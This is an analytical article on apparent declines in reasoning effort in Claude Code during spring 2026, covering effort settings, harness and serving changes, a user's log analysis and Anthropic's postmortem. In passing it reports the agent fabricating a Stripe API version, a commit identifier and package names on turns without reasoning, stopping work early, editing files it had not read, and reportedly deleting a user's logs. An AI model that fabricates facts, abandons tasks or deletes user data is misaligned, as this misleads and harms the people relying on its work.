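# Are frontier models thinking less? Separating changes in the model from changes in how it is served and tested

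## What reasoning effort is and which layers can change it

Reasoning effort is the amount of work an AI model puts into a request, much of which is text the model writes for itself before it answers. Users have repeatedly reported that a model reasons for less time, or answers worse, than it did some weeks or one release earlier. Some of these reports include measurements, such as an April 2026 analysis of logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which showed that the median length of the model's thinking had fallen by about two thirds. Identifying what changed is harder.

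The company may have altered the model, but a lower default setting, new instructions in the software around the model, a different mix of tasks, or a decision to display less of the thinking could also produce the same curve. Drift is the usual name for a change over time in what a product puts out under one name, whatever the cause. Finding the source of drift requires some knowledge of how a request becomes an answer.

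### Thinking tokens

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) describes the process. Software on the server splits the incoming text into tokens, and the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system picks one from near the top, adds it to the sequence and repeats the computation, so a 200-token response takes 200 passes. The model's weights are the billions of numbers that turn input into probabilities. Training sets them, and nothing a user types changes them.

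A reasoning model runs the same loop but writes working notes as well as an answer. In these notes, called reasoning tokens or thinking tokens, it works through a problem before or between the visible outputs. *What Is Reasoning* (2026), by the programmer Armin Ronacher, explains how this works in GPT-OSS, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. The model emits a marker that opens an "analysis" channel, writes its notes there in ordinary words, and then emits further markers that open a "final" channel for the answer. A parser sends the two channels to different places. The notes stay in the model's input for the rest of the turn, and the model draws on them as it writes the answer.

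Reasoning tokens often outnumber the tokens in the answer. According to OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, the models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. In a sample usage record from an earlier edition of the guide, *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning tokens. OpenAI and Anthropic both bill reasoning tokens as output tokens.

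A measure of thinking length needs a unit, either tokens or characters, and a span. The span may be a block (one unbroken stretch of thinking), a turn (everything the model does in response to one user message) or a whole task. Current models also think between tool calls, such as reading a file or running a program, so one turn of a coding agent can contain many blocks.

### Effort settings and adaptive thinking

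Earlier APIs, which programs use to send requests to a model, let developers cap the number of tokens used for thinking. Newer ones offer an effort setting with values such as low, medium and high. Anthropic's current models have five levels, from low to max, and some OpenAI models add "minimal" and "none". The setting is looser than a cap. Anthropic's documentation page *Effort* calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget".

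In GPT-OSS, the reasoning effort setting is a line in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the input), such as "Reasoning: low". Training determines how the model responds to that line. Anthropic's closed models seem to work similarly. The effort value goes into the prompt, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, and Hallie writes that the models learned in training how to behave at each level. The meaning of a label such as "medium" therefore depends on the model that learned it. Anthropic warns developers that the same level produces different amounts of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

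Anthropic's effort setting also affects what Claude does outside its thinking. At lower effort, Claude makes fewer tool calls, reads fewer files, checks less of its work and is quicker to ask the user for context it could have looked up. So a cut in effort can look like carelessness even to someone who never reads the thinking.

With adaptive thinking, the model decides on each turn whether to think and for how long, instead of using a fixed token budget. According to Anthropic, Claude almost always thinks at high effort, may skip thinking on simple queries at medium, and keeps thinking to a minimum at low. When the model skips thinking, the turn contains no thinking block. OpenAI's models also adapt within an effort level, using fewer tokens on simpler tasks.

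This makes medians easy to misread. Suppose a model takes ten turns, spending 100 thinking tokens on each of six easy ones and 2,000 on each of four hard ones. The median is 100, both per turn and per thinking block. If the model stops thinking on the easy turns and changes nothing else, total thinking falls only from 8,600 tokens to 8,000. In the same logs, the median per turn falls from 100 to zero, while the median per block rises from 100 to 2,000 because the short blocks are no longer in the sample.

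Users rarely see a model's raw thinking. Anthropic never returns it. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the customer receives either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, along with a "signature", an encrypted copy of the full reasoning that only Anthropic's servers can read. OpenAI also withholds the raw text and sends summaries only on request, but it reports the exact number of reasoning tokens in each response.

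### One request from user to answer

When a developer asks Claude Code to find out why a login test fails, seven layers lie between that request and the thinking length plotted on a chart. A change in any of them can change the plotted length.

How much a model thinks depends first on the task. An obscure bug calls for more thinking than a misspelt variable, so a user whose work shifts from design to routine edits will see less thinking even if nothing else changes. The wording of the prompt also has an effect. According to Anthropic, adding "Please think hard before responding" to a message makes Claude more likely to think on that turn, and telling it to answer directly suppresses thinking.

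Claude Code then combines the developer's message with tool definitions, project notes, the conversation so far and any open files, and sends everything as one request. Claude Code is a harness, the software around a model that supplies its system prompt, tools, memory and context. A sentence in the system prompt about when to think shifts the threshold for thinking on every turn of the conversation. A harness can also turn off thinking or lose earlier reasoning by accident. If it switches thinking on or off in the middle of a turn, Anthropic's API disables thinking for that request without raising an error. On GPT-6.2 and later, OpenAI's API drops earlier reasoning from the model's context if the harness has edited the conversation that preceded that reasoning.

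The request includes an effort value, which the developer may not have chosen. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration* documentation, Claude Code first checks an environment variable, then a level picked during the session, a launch option, saved settings, and finally the model's default. That default can differ from the one that applies when a program calls the API directly.

| Model | Default effort through the API | Default effort in Claude Code |
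|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | high | xhigh |
| Claude Opus 5 | high | high |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | medium | medium |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | high | medium |

A separate default determines whether thinking is on at all. If an API request leaves out the thinking field, thinking is off for Opus 4.8 and adaptive for Opus 5.

Routing is the automatic choice of which model, server or setting handles a request, and some of it happens in the harness. If Opus 5.5 runs behind Claude Code and a safety classifier flags a request as cybersecurity, Claude Code by default reruns the request on the older Opus 4.8 and keeps the session on that model. The session also keeps the flagged request's effort level, so a session at medium stays at medium even though Opus 4.8 defaults to high. Anthropic notes that this can happen on a session's first message, because the project notes are sent with it and may contain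 security material. Claude Code prints a notice in the main conversation, but a later chart of thinking length may not show the switch.

The next layer is the serving stack, the provider's hardware and software for running the model, including its caches and the numerical precision of its arithmetic. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which picks each token from the model's probabilities, as parts that can change while the model stays the same. Most such changes should be small, but when a previously stable model starts behaving differently, Anthropic considers an infrastructure update the most likely cause.

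The weights come into play only after that. A snapshot is a fixed version of a model, often with a date in its name, and an alias is a name that the provider can point at a newer version. It isn't always clear from a name which of the two it is. On Anthropic's API, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the latest dated snapshot, whereas "claude-sonnet-4-6" is itself a snapshot, whose weights and configuration the company says it will never update. In Claude Code, "opus" is an alias that points to Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's own API and to Opus 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry, a cloud service, so two people who type it on the same day may be using different weights.

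The last layer is the log that records the result. Anthropic bills for the full thinking, so the billed tokens do not match the displayed summary, and a log that counts the summary's characters reflects how the summariser writes as well as how much the model thinks. Logged settings can also mislead. According to OpenAI's documentation, if a program changes effort partway through a conversation with an OpenAI model, the effort field in each response still shows the original value.

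### Five claims behind one chart

With this many layers, a two-thirds fall in median thinking length could have several causes. People who argue over a chart of such a fall tend to conflate five claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. The same snapshot thinks less at the same setting. To test this, someone has to send the same prompts to one snapshot on two dates, with effort set explicitly and the harness unchanged, and compare the reasoning tokens. The amount a model writes can vary a lot for a single prompt, so each date needs many runs. A fall under those conditions would point to the serving stack, or else to a breach of the promise about fixed weights, which customers cannot inspect for themselves.
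2. A new release thinks less than the old one. Here the comparison is between two snapshots on the same tasks. One effort level is not enough, because the labels do not correspond across models; a fair test runs several levels on each. Nor is a confirmed fall necessarily a fault. GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models in several evaluations while using substantially fewer output tokens, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*.
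3. The provider lowered the default setting. Published documentation may be all the evidence anyone needs. The comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* gives high as the default for Opus 5 and medium for Opus 5.5, so a program that omits the effort value and swaps only the model name gets a new model and a lower setting at once. Without such a document, the test is to request the old level explicitly. If thinking length recovers, the default explains the fall.
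4. Less of the thinking is visible. Token counts from the bill or the usage record, set beside the displayed text, would show this. Anthropic returned summaries by default up to Opus 4.6 and has returned an empty field by default since Opus 4.7. A script that counted visible characters, and never asked for summaries, would have recorded a drop to zero at that point, however much the model went on thinking.
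5. The answers are worse. Only scored answers bear on this directly, from the same tasks under the same evaluation setup, meaning everything in a test other than the model: prompts, harness, settings, scoring and number of runs. Thinking length is at most a clue to why the scores moved.

Worse answers can come from a change in a model's behaviour (what it does under the conditions tested) without any loss of capability (what it can do under good conditions). When FutureSearch, a company that builds research and forecasting agents, tested Claude Opus 4.6 on web research at low effort, the model seemed to ignore a system prompt that told it to reason thoroughly. At medium effort, it followed the instructions on when and how to search. The model had the capability throughout, but the low effort setting had changed its behaviour.

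Hallie gives users a similar rule of thumb for judging whether a failure came from too little knowledge or too little effort. Skipped files and unrun tests suggest too little effort, while a confident wrong answer after careful work with all the relevant context suggests a limit of the model. Users can check by rerunning the failed task at higher effort. If the model now succeeds reliably, it had the capability. Repeated failure is harder to interpret, because a fault in the serving stack can impair a capable model at every effort setting.

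## Evidence from users' session logs: the Claude Code analysis of April 2026

The figure of a two-thirds fall in Claude Code's thinking comes from issue 42796 on GitHub, where Anthropic takes bug reports for the tool. Stella Laurenzo, who directs an AI group at the chip maker AMD, filed the issue in early April 2026. Laurenzo declared Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks" in the issue, according to the news site Claw Times. The engineer Ben Vanik supplied the data and posted the analysis separately as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). Claude wrote the text of the analysis from Vanik's logs.

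Claude Code stores full logs of every session on the user's machine, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) has described. The logs contain the prompts, the tool calls, the answers and whatever thinking the server returns. Vanik's logs cover compiler and graphics-driver work from 30 January to 1 April 2026. There are 6,852 session files, with 17,871 thinking blocks and 234,760 tool calls. Most of January is missing because, according to Vanik, Claude had deleted those logs.

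### What changed in the logs

Up to 8 February, the median thinking block was an estimated 2,200 characters long. By late February the estimate was about 720, a fall of 67%. It was about 560 in the first five days of March and about 600 from 12 March onwards.

Claude also began to read less before editing. A careful coding agent reads a file, and often several related ones, before editing it. Claude made 6.6 file reads per edit up to 12 February, but only 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. By then, a third of its edits were to files it had not recently read. Some of these edits broke the surrounding code or put a new declaration between a comment and the function it described.

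| Measure | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar | 24 Mar–1 Apr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | – |
| Edits to files not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | – |
| Changes that rewrote a whole file | 4.9% | – | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| Visible self-corrections ("oh wait") per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 26.6 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |

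The first column rests on much less data than the next two. Vanik reports 72 edits to unread files, which were 6.2% of all edits, and says that edits were 7.1% of all tool calls. This implies about 1,160 edits and 16,000 tool calls for the fortnight, or 7% of the whole data set. At 0.9 interruptions per thousand calls, there were about 15 interruptions.

The figure commentators repeated most often comes from Vanik's stop hook, a script that Claude Code runs whenever the model is about to end its turn. The script searches Claude's last message for phrases such as "should I continue", "known limitation" and "good stopping point". If it finds one, it blocks the stop and prompts Claude to continue. It blocked 173 stops in the 17 days after 8 March, about ten a day, and none before that date.

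The earlier zero is weak evidence. Vanik wrote the hook in response to the behaviour it catches, adding each phrase after a specific incident, and does not say when it went into use, so it may not have existed in February. Searching February's transcripts for the same phrases would have been a fair comparison. The count is also uncertain, since the five categories of phrase add up to 149 and the daily figures to 176. The hook also changed the sessions it was measuring, because each firing made Claude do work it had been about to leave undone.

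Some of the percentages are based on only a few cases. The word "simplest" became 642% more common in the user's prompts, which Vanik takes as a sign that the user was naming a new habit of Claude's. The word totals imply a rise from 4 uses to 19. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a reassessment on a blog about coding agents, repeats the 642% but attributes the word to the model. Claude also used the word more often, but the increase was smaller, from 2.7 to 6.3 times per thousand tool calls.

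### Estimating hidden thinking from a signature

The thinking text disappeared from Vanik's logs during March. The share of thinking blocks without text rose from 1.5% on 5 March to 58.4% on 8 March, and from 12 March onward no block had any. Each block still had its signature, the encrypted copy of the reasoning. McCanna's *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* also describes finding a 600-character signature with no text.

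Encryption roughly preserves length, so a longer signature should mean more thinking. Vanik checked this on the 7,146 blocks that had both a signature and visible text. The two lengths had a Pearson correlation of 0.971, where 1 would mean all the points lie on a straight line. Vanik then estimated thinking length from signature length, apparently using a fixed multiplier of about 0.378, since this fits every row of the report's time-of-day tables. For example, a median signature of 1,464 characters gives an estimate of 553 characters of thinking.

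The estimate hardly matters up to 5 March, because almost every block still had its text and anyone with the logs can measure the fall from 2,200 characters to 720 directly. The signature is still a useful cross-check for those weeks, since a terser summariser would shorten the visible text but not the signature.

The figure of about 600 characters from 12 March onwards depends entirely on the proxy, because by then no block included its text. Anthropic might have begun compressing the reasoning before encrypting it, or changed what else goes into the signature. Either change would alter the signature's length even if the thinking stayed the same. The high correlation doesn't rule this out. If every signature after 12 March were 30% shorter for the same thinking, longer thoughts would still have longer signatures and the correlation would stay high, but every estimate would be 30% too low.

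Using a fixed multiplier also causes a smaller error. Suppose each signature consists of 400 characters of overhead plus two for every character of thinking. If the thinking fell from 2,200 characters to 600, a drop of 73%, the signature would fall from 4,800 characters to 1,600, a drop of only 67%, so the proxy would understate the fall.

The estimate barely changed when the text vanished, going from about 560 characters just before to about 600 just after, which favours the proxy. If the display change had also introduced a new signature format, the estimate should have jumped, unless a real change in thinking happened to cancel the effect. Vanik could have tested the proxy further by calculating the ratio of text to signature for each week separately, instead of pooling all 7,146 pairs.

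The signature data also led to a claim that Anthropic was rationing thinking according to server load. The median signature length varied 2.6-fold across the hours of the day before 8 March and 8.8-fold afterwards. Vanik calls this "consistent with a load-sensitive allocation system", and Agent Hypervisor repeats the larger figure. But the peak, at 1 a.m. Pacific time, comes from 13 blocks. Without that hour and 6 a.m., which has 50 blocks, the medians range from 988 to 2,616 characters. This is the same 2.6-fold variation as before 8 March, so it is not evidence of rationing.

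### Cherny's reply and the order of events

Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code team, replied on GitHub and copied the reply to Hacker News, a discussion site. His first point was that hiding the thinking changed only the display, and that the model thinks as much as before. Claude Code had begun to attach an extra instruction, called a header, to each request so that the server could skip writing summaries, which reduces delay. Claude might have mistaken hidden thinking for missing thinking when it analysed the logs.

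This does little to weaken the main finding, because Vanik counted the hidden blocks separately and the large fall came while the text was still visible. Vanik had also recorded the traffic between Claude Code and the server and found no thinking text in it. The text was therefore not reaching the user's machine, whereas Cherny's phrase "UI-only change" suggests that only the display had changed. The thinking itself could still have been unaffected, as Cherny claimed.

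Cherny then named two changes that could have reduced thinking. Adaptive thinking became the default on 9 February, when Claude Opus 4.6 launched, and the default effort fell to medium on 3 March. (Anthropic later dated the second change to 4 March, according to Agent Hypervisor.) Cherny introduced both as February changes, despite the March date. Cherny wrote that medium effort was the best balance of intelligence, delay and cost for most users, and Claude Code had announced the change in a dialog box. At least one user in the Hacker News thread did not notice it until output quality dropped.

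The change in default effort came too late to explain the fall in February. Median thinking had already dropped to about 720 characters before that change. This drop of 1,480 characters was more than 90% of the 1,600 lost between the baseline and mid-March.

Lower effort could still have made Claude more careless in March. File reads per edit fell from 3.2 in the week of 23 February to 1.7 in the week of 16 March. But it is doubtful that the new default effort level affected this team, because a level that the user picks overrides it. *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), a commentary on the affair, reports that Laurenzo told Cherny in reply that the team had been running at maximum effort for some time. If they had started before March, the new default never applied to them.

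The start of adaptive thinking fits the dates much better. Vanik's baseline for thinking length ends on 8 February, the day before adaptive thinking began. But Cherny says Opus 4.6 launched at the same time, and Vanik does not separate the blocks by model, so much of the baseline may describe an older model. In that case, the fall in thinking length could come from the new model, the new way of allotting thinking, or both, and the logs cannot show how much each contributed.

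Claude's file reads per edit had already fallen sharply before adaptive thinking, the new effort default and the hidden text. The ratio was 21.8 in the week of 26 January and 6.3 in the following week, which ended on 8 February. This 71% drop is about as large in proportion as the headline fall from 6.6 to 2.0. It may be noise, since the logs cover only the last three days of the first week, or the work may have changed. Either way, the ratio can change greatly without any of the causes that Cherny and Vanik discuss.

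Hidden thinking is the explanation that fits the data worst. Vanik writes that its rollout "correlates precisely" with the loss of quality, but reads per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first thinking block appeared without its text. Agent Hypervisor likewise concludes that the measured changes in behaviour are real but that Vanik's account of their cause goes beyond the evidence. Anthropic later confirmed three faults in Claude Code, which the next section examines, but all of them date from March or April, so they can't explain the decline in February.

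### Turns with no reasoning at all

Within hours, Cherny had read five transcripts from bad sessions whose IDs another user had sent in. Anthropic's records showed high effort on every request, so the effort default could not explain the errors. Claude had produced no reasoning on the turns where it made up a version number for the payment company Stripe's API, the end of a commit identifier and a list of software packages. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny concluded that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning to certain turns, and recommended a setting that turns adaptive thinking off.

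This comparison avoids some of the problems in Vanik's data, because the user and the effort setting were the same throughout. But the user had picked out sessions that went wrong, and Cherny did not report how many turns without reasoning went well. There could be many, since Claude is supposed to skip thinking on some easy turns. Three fabrications in ten turns without reasoning would be alarming, but three in a thousand might be no worse than the rate on turns with reasoning.

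Turning adaptive thinking off gave mixed results. One user in the thread reported a huge improvement. Another, apparently the one whose sessions Cherny had read, soon had similar failures with it off and later wrote that the setting did not solve the problem. Agent Hypervisor mentions a third who saw no fabrications in 20 hours but used 30 to 40% more tokens. None of them compared the two modes on the same tasks.

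The empty turns also don't explain the falling median. Vanik measured thinking per block, and skipping thinking on easy turns raises that median. For it to fall, some blocks must have become shorter or short blocks must have become more common.

Agent Hypervisor's first version treated the empty turns as the central finding. The blog withdrew that emphasis after Anthropic published its investigation, because empty turns are not among the three confirmed faults. It suggests that the medium effort default may have caused them, but this cannot explain the empty turns in the five transcripts, where every request specified high effort.

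### A workload that grew and changed

Claw Times quotes Laurenzo describing the logs as coming from a "very consistent, high complexity work environment". The cost appendix in Vanik's report describes less consistent work. In February the user ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of IREE, an open-source compiler project. In early March, encouraged by the results, the user began running five to ten or more at a time across ten projects. A quarter of March's requests came from Bureau, a system for coordinating many agents.

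About 26% of the March requests came from subagents, copies of Claude that the main session starts for jobs such as research and code review. Delegating work to them could lower the number of file reads per edit without any loss of care. If a subagent reads five files and reports back, the main session can make an informed edit to a file it has not opened. Vanik does not explain how such cases are counted in the ratio.

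Engineers who run more sessions also have less attention for each one. Someone watching ten agents instead of two writes shorter, less careful prompts and takes longer to notice mistakes. This could make interruptions, self-corrections and repeated edits more frequent.

The cost figures, which show a far greater increase, cannot be right. Requests rise 80-fold from February to March, and the estimated cost at API prices rises from $345 to $42,121. But the same table has 5,608 user prompts in February and only 1,498 requests to the model. Every prompt needs at least one request, so most of February's requests must be missing from the count, although Vanik marks only January as incomplete. It is impossible to tell how much of the 80-fold rise is real.

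The baseline for thinking length also rests on few blocks. From 30 January to 7 March, the median estimate was only 553 characters in working hours and 607 off-peak. Blocks from the first ten days had a median of 2,200, so a large number of them would have raised the overall figures. The reported collapse is therefore measured against a small group of early blocks, all from a time when the user was doing a narrower kind of work.

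### How a median can fall by 73%

A change in the mix of tasks can lower a median just as a change in the model can. Two invented sets of logs, each with 100 thinking blocks, show how.

In the first, 60 blocks come from routine steps and 40 from hard ones. Claude used to write 2,200 characters on a routine step and now writes 600. On hard steps, where thinking probably matters most, it still writes 4,000. The median falls by 73%, from 2,200 to 600, because more than half of the blocks are routine. The mean falls by only 33%, from 2,920 to 1,960.

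In the second set the model stays the same, and Claude writes 600 characters on every routine step and 4,000 on every hard one, before and after. The only change is in the share of blocks that are routine steps, which rises from 40% to 60%. This lowers the median from 4,000 characters to 600, while the mean falls by about a quarter.

| Invented case | Before | After | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
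| Model thinks less on routine steps | 60 blocks of 2,200, 40 of 4,000 | 60 blocks of 600, 40 of 4,000 | 2,200 to 600 | 2,920 to 1,960 |
| Work becomes more routine | 40 blocks of 600, 60 of 4,000 | 60 blocks of 600, 40 of 4,000 | 4,000 to 600 | 2,640 to 1,960 |

The two cases produce identical logs in the later period, so only data from the earlier period could distinguish them, and Vanik has less of that. A histogram of the baseline blocks would have helped, but Vanik published only medians. A cluster around 2,200 characters that later moved to 600 would look like the first case, whereas two clusters that stayed in place but changed in size would look like the second.

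Because the analysis measures thinking per block, the decline may have another explanation. Agent Hypervisor notes that turning off adaptive thinking on Opus 4.6 also turns off thinking between tool calls, so adaptive thinking may have split long stretches of thought into several short ones. If Claude once wrote a single block of 2,400 characters at the start of a turn and now writes four blocks of 600 characters over the course of it, the median per block falls by 75% while the total stays the same.

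Vanik's tables allow a rough check on this for March, but not for the baseline. They imply about 6,100 thinking blocks and 125,000 tool calls up to 7 March, and 11,750 blocks and 110,000 calls afterwards. That is one block for every 20 calls before the change of period and one for every nine after it. The median block length hardly differed. Unless the longest blocks shrank a good deal, Claude did more thinking per tool call from 8 March, in the weeks that Vanik calls degraded. Experiments are a better guide than logs to whether more thinking would have improved the work.

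### The fields that were missing

A single field in another set of Claude Code logs from the same spring revealed a change in how Anthropic served the model. Anthropic's servers temporarily keep a processed copy of a conversation so that they don't have to process all of it again for the next request. Claude Code's logs record whether each copy is set to last an hour or five minutes. Agent Hypervisor reports that the developer Sean Swanson examined 119,866 requests and found only one-hour copies for the 33 days up to 5 March. From 8 March, between 83% and 93% of new copies had the five-minute limit. Jarred Sumner of Anthropic confirmed that the change was intentional. Swanson did not need a proxy or a baseline of typical work, because the logs recorded the setting itself.

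An exact count of thinking tokens in every response, including zeros, would have been the most useful field for measuring thinking, and Vanik asks Anthropic for it in the report. It would have replaced the signature estimate, identified the turns with no thinking, and allowed totals per turn and per task. The effort value and thinking mode of each request would have shown whether the new default ever reached Laurenzo's team. The exact model version would have let Vanik separate Opus 4.6 responses from those of whichever model came before it.

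To account for the mix of tasks, an analysis needs labels for the kind of work and for whether a main session or a subagent did it. Some of this information was already available. Claude Code stores its logs by project, so Vanik could have compared February and March within a single compiler project. In the second invented case, comparing routine steps only with each other would have shown no change.

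Even better records would not separate the effect of adaptive thinking from that of the new model, since Cherny gives both the same date. Vanik could have isolated adaptive thinking by using the setting Cherny recommended to turn it off in a random half of new sessions. Both halves would then have the same model and the same mix of work, so any difference in reads per edit or in interruptions would come from the thinking mode. With more than a hundred session files a day on average, a week or two would probably have been enough. The experiment would measure the effect of the whole mode, though, including the thinking between tool calls, which is also lost when a user turns adaptive thinking off.

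## Evidence from a provider's own investigation: Anthropic's April 2026 postmortem

Anthropic had the records that Vanik lacked. Its engineers could look up the effort value on any request, the version of Claude Code that sent it, and that version's code. On 23 April 2026, they published a postmortem, an engineering report on a failure. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in Claude Code that also affected the related products Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork.

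| Change | Dates given by Anthropic | Models | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March–7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Default setting |
| Caching fault that discarded earlier reasoning on every turn after an idle hour | 26 March–10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Harness (context management) |
| Instruction limiting the length of text | 16–20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Harness (system prompt) |

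Only the change to the default effort level directly reduced how much Claude thought. The caching fault removed thinking that Claude had already done, and the length limit applied to what Claude wrote between tool calls and in its final answers.

### The effort default and its end date

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February with effort set to high. At that level it sometimes thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and far less delay on most tasks, so the company made it the default. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added start-up notices and an effort selector, but most people stayed on medium. The company now calls the change "the wrong tradeoff".

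This confirms that anyone who didn't change the setting got less reasoning. It doesn't show how much less, because Anthropic published no token counts and described the quality only as "slightly lower".

The end date is also incomplete. Anthropic's *Changelog*, the public list of updates to Claude Code, shows that the return to high effort on 7 April covered Team and Enterprise customers and people using an API key or a cloud platform. It does not mention Pro and Max, the individual plans, in that change. Subscribers to those plans got high effort on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 only with version 2.1.117, according to the release notes in NewReleases' *anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117*. Anthropic lists the change in its digest for 20–24 April. Individual subscribers waited about two weeks longer than the postmortem implies, and their fix came one version after the release that was meant to have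 resolved everything.

### How the caching fault worked

Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so on later turns the model still has access to its reasons for earlier edits and commands. Cherny explained in mfiguiere's Hacker News thread on the postmortem that the server normally has to process only the latest message because the rest of the conversation is cached. After an idle hour the cached copy is gone, and the server has to process the whole conversation again. In an extreme case that means more than 900,000 tokens at once, which consumes a large share of a subscriber's usage limit.

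Suppose a developer spends the morning on a bug with Claude, goes to lunch and returns after 70 minutes. The conversation contains twenty thinking blocks, one of which explains why Claude ruled out the database as the cause. Anthropic planned to drop the old thinking once, when the developer came back, because a shorter conversation costs less to process again. Claude would then keep its new reasoning as usual. Anthropic had also tried cutting old messages and tool results, but according to Cherny, cutting the thinking worked best.

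Claude Code failed to switch the instruction off, so every later request made the API keep only the most recent thinking block and discard the earlier ones. The prompts, tool calls and edits remained, but the reasoning behind them was lost. Five turns later, Claude could see which files it had changed but had only its latest thinking block to explain why. If the developer sent a follow-up while Claude was using a tool, the message counted as a new turn, and Claude lost the reasoning from the current turn too.

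Users saw Claude repeat itself, forget decisions and choose odd tools. The problem could easily have been invisible in a chart of thinking length, because Claude could still write as much as before on each turn. It may even have written more, since it had to redo earlier reasoning.

The fault also caused cache misses. The server can reuse a cached copy only if the start of the new request matches it, and each request now lacked thinking that the previous one had contained, so the server had to repeat work. Anthropic believes this is why some users hit their limits sooner than expected. One commenter in the mfiguiere thread reported using a week's quota in under 24 hours on a routine job, with the same models as before. But the cut in cache lifetime from an hour to five minutes, which Swanson had found in Claude Code's logs from early March, could also have made users reach their limits sooner.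 The postmortem doesn't mention that cut.

Anthropic published no count of affected sessions, so it is hard to tell how many people the fault affected. Anthropic calls idle sessions a corner case, but Willison (2026) had eleven of them open when the postmortem came out and estimated that he spent more time prompting in them than in fresh ones. However, a separate change to how thinking was displayed happened to suppress the fault in most command-line sessions, so even someone who works as Willison does may never have encountered it.

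### Why it looked like one long decline

The changes reached different users at different times. Three invented users of Opus 4.6 would have had quite different springs:

| User | 4–25 March | 26 March–9 April | 10–15 April | 16–20 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max subscriber on the default effort, short sessions | Less thinking | Less thinking | Less thinking | Less thinking, terser text |
| Team customer who chose high effort and leaves sessions open overnight | Normal | Forgetful | Normal | Terser text |
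| Programmer calling the API directly | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal |

If the first two compared their experiences online, they would disagree about when the problem began and what it was. Together, their complaints would look like a single decline from early March to late April, with symptoms that nobody could clearly define.

By Anthropic's dates, nothing was wrong between 10 and 16 April. But on 14 April, Fortune (2026) reported that many developers and heavy users found Claude ignoring instructions, taking shortcuts and making more mistakes. Some of them may have been describing earlier weeks. Another possible reason, based on the changelog, is that Pro and Max subscribers were still on medium effort.

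Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the reports from the usual complaints. Claude's output varies a lot even when nothing has changed. A commenter in the mfiguiere thread gave it nearly the same specification several times with the same settings. The first and last plans were good, but the ones in between were far worse.

Many Anthropic staff were also using internal builds for testing new features rather than the public build, and an internal experiment with message queues made the caching fault harder to reproduce. When engineers tried the public build, the display change hid the fault. Automated tests were unlikely to find it, because a test that runs without an hour's pause never triggers it. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

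Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant repositories, and Opus 4.6 did not.

### The length limit and the 3% drop

Opus 4.7 tends to write at length. Anthropic says this makes it smarter on hard problems but uses more tokens. Before the launch, the company added a line to Claude Code's system prompt telling the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit most final answers to 100 words. Anthropic found no loss of quality in several weeks of internal testing and released the change with Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

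The investigators then ran ablations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. The model and the tasks stay the same, so a difference in score between the full and shortened prompts points to the missing line. The investigators also used a broader set of evaluations than before the launch. On one of these, the length limit lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by about 3%, and Anthropic withdrew the limit on 20 April.

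This is the postmortem's only controlled experiment, and Anthropic describes it in two sentences, without naming the evaluation, giving the number of tasks or saying whether 3% means percentage points. Detecting so small an effect takes many tasks. If a model passes about 60% of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference between two independent runs is about three points, as large as the drop. A three-point drop would reach twice the standard error only with about 2,100 tasks per prompt. Testing many prompt lines on many evaluations will also produce a few drops by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation here because the same drop appeared in two models.

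Even so, a 3% drop on one evaluation is much smaller than the decline users were describing. The instruction was in use for only four days, so it can't account for complaints from March. Anthropic wrote it while tuning Claude Code for Opus 4.7 but also sent it to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The company now promises to restrict such changes to the model they are meant for.

### How far to trust a provider's own account

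Much of the postmortem is credible because it is specific and embarrassing. Anthropic admits to a bad default, a bug that got past human and automated reviewers, and a prompt that made its newest model worse on launch day. It gives dates and version numbers and quotes the offending instruction. Outsiders can check some of these details, and the changelog has already shown that one date is too early.

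Anthropic's claim that the API and the inference layer were unaffected is harder to check. It says it was "able to immediately confirm" this, but it does not describe the test or publish any data. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* points out that infrastructure bugs, including the routing fault of September 2025, had caused earlier complaints about Claude. The claim is plausible, since three faults in the harness explain many of the symptoms from March onwards. Statistical tests on the API would be better evidence than Anthropic's statement.

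Anthropic also says that it never intentionally degrades its models. This can be true even when a company deliberately lowers the default effort, because the model at any given setting stays the same. The distinction made little practical difference to the many users who never changed the default.

The postmortem doesn't mention February's switch to adaptive thinking. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* observes that the symptoms in Vanik's logs "align closely" with Anthropic's three causes, but the steepest fall in those logs came before any of them.

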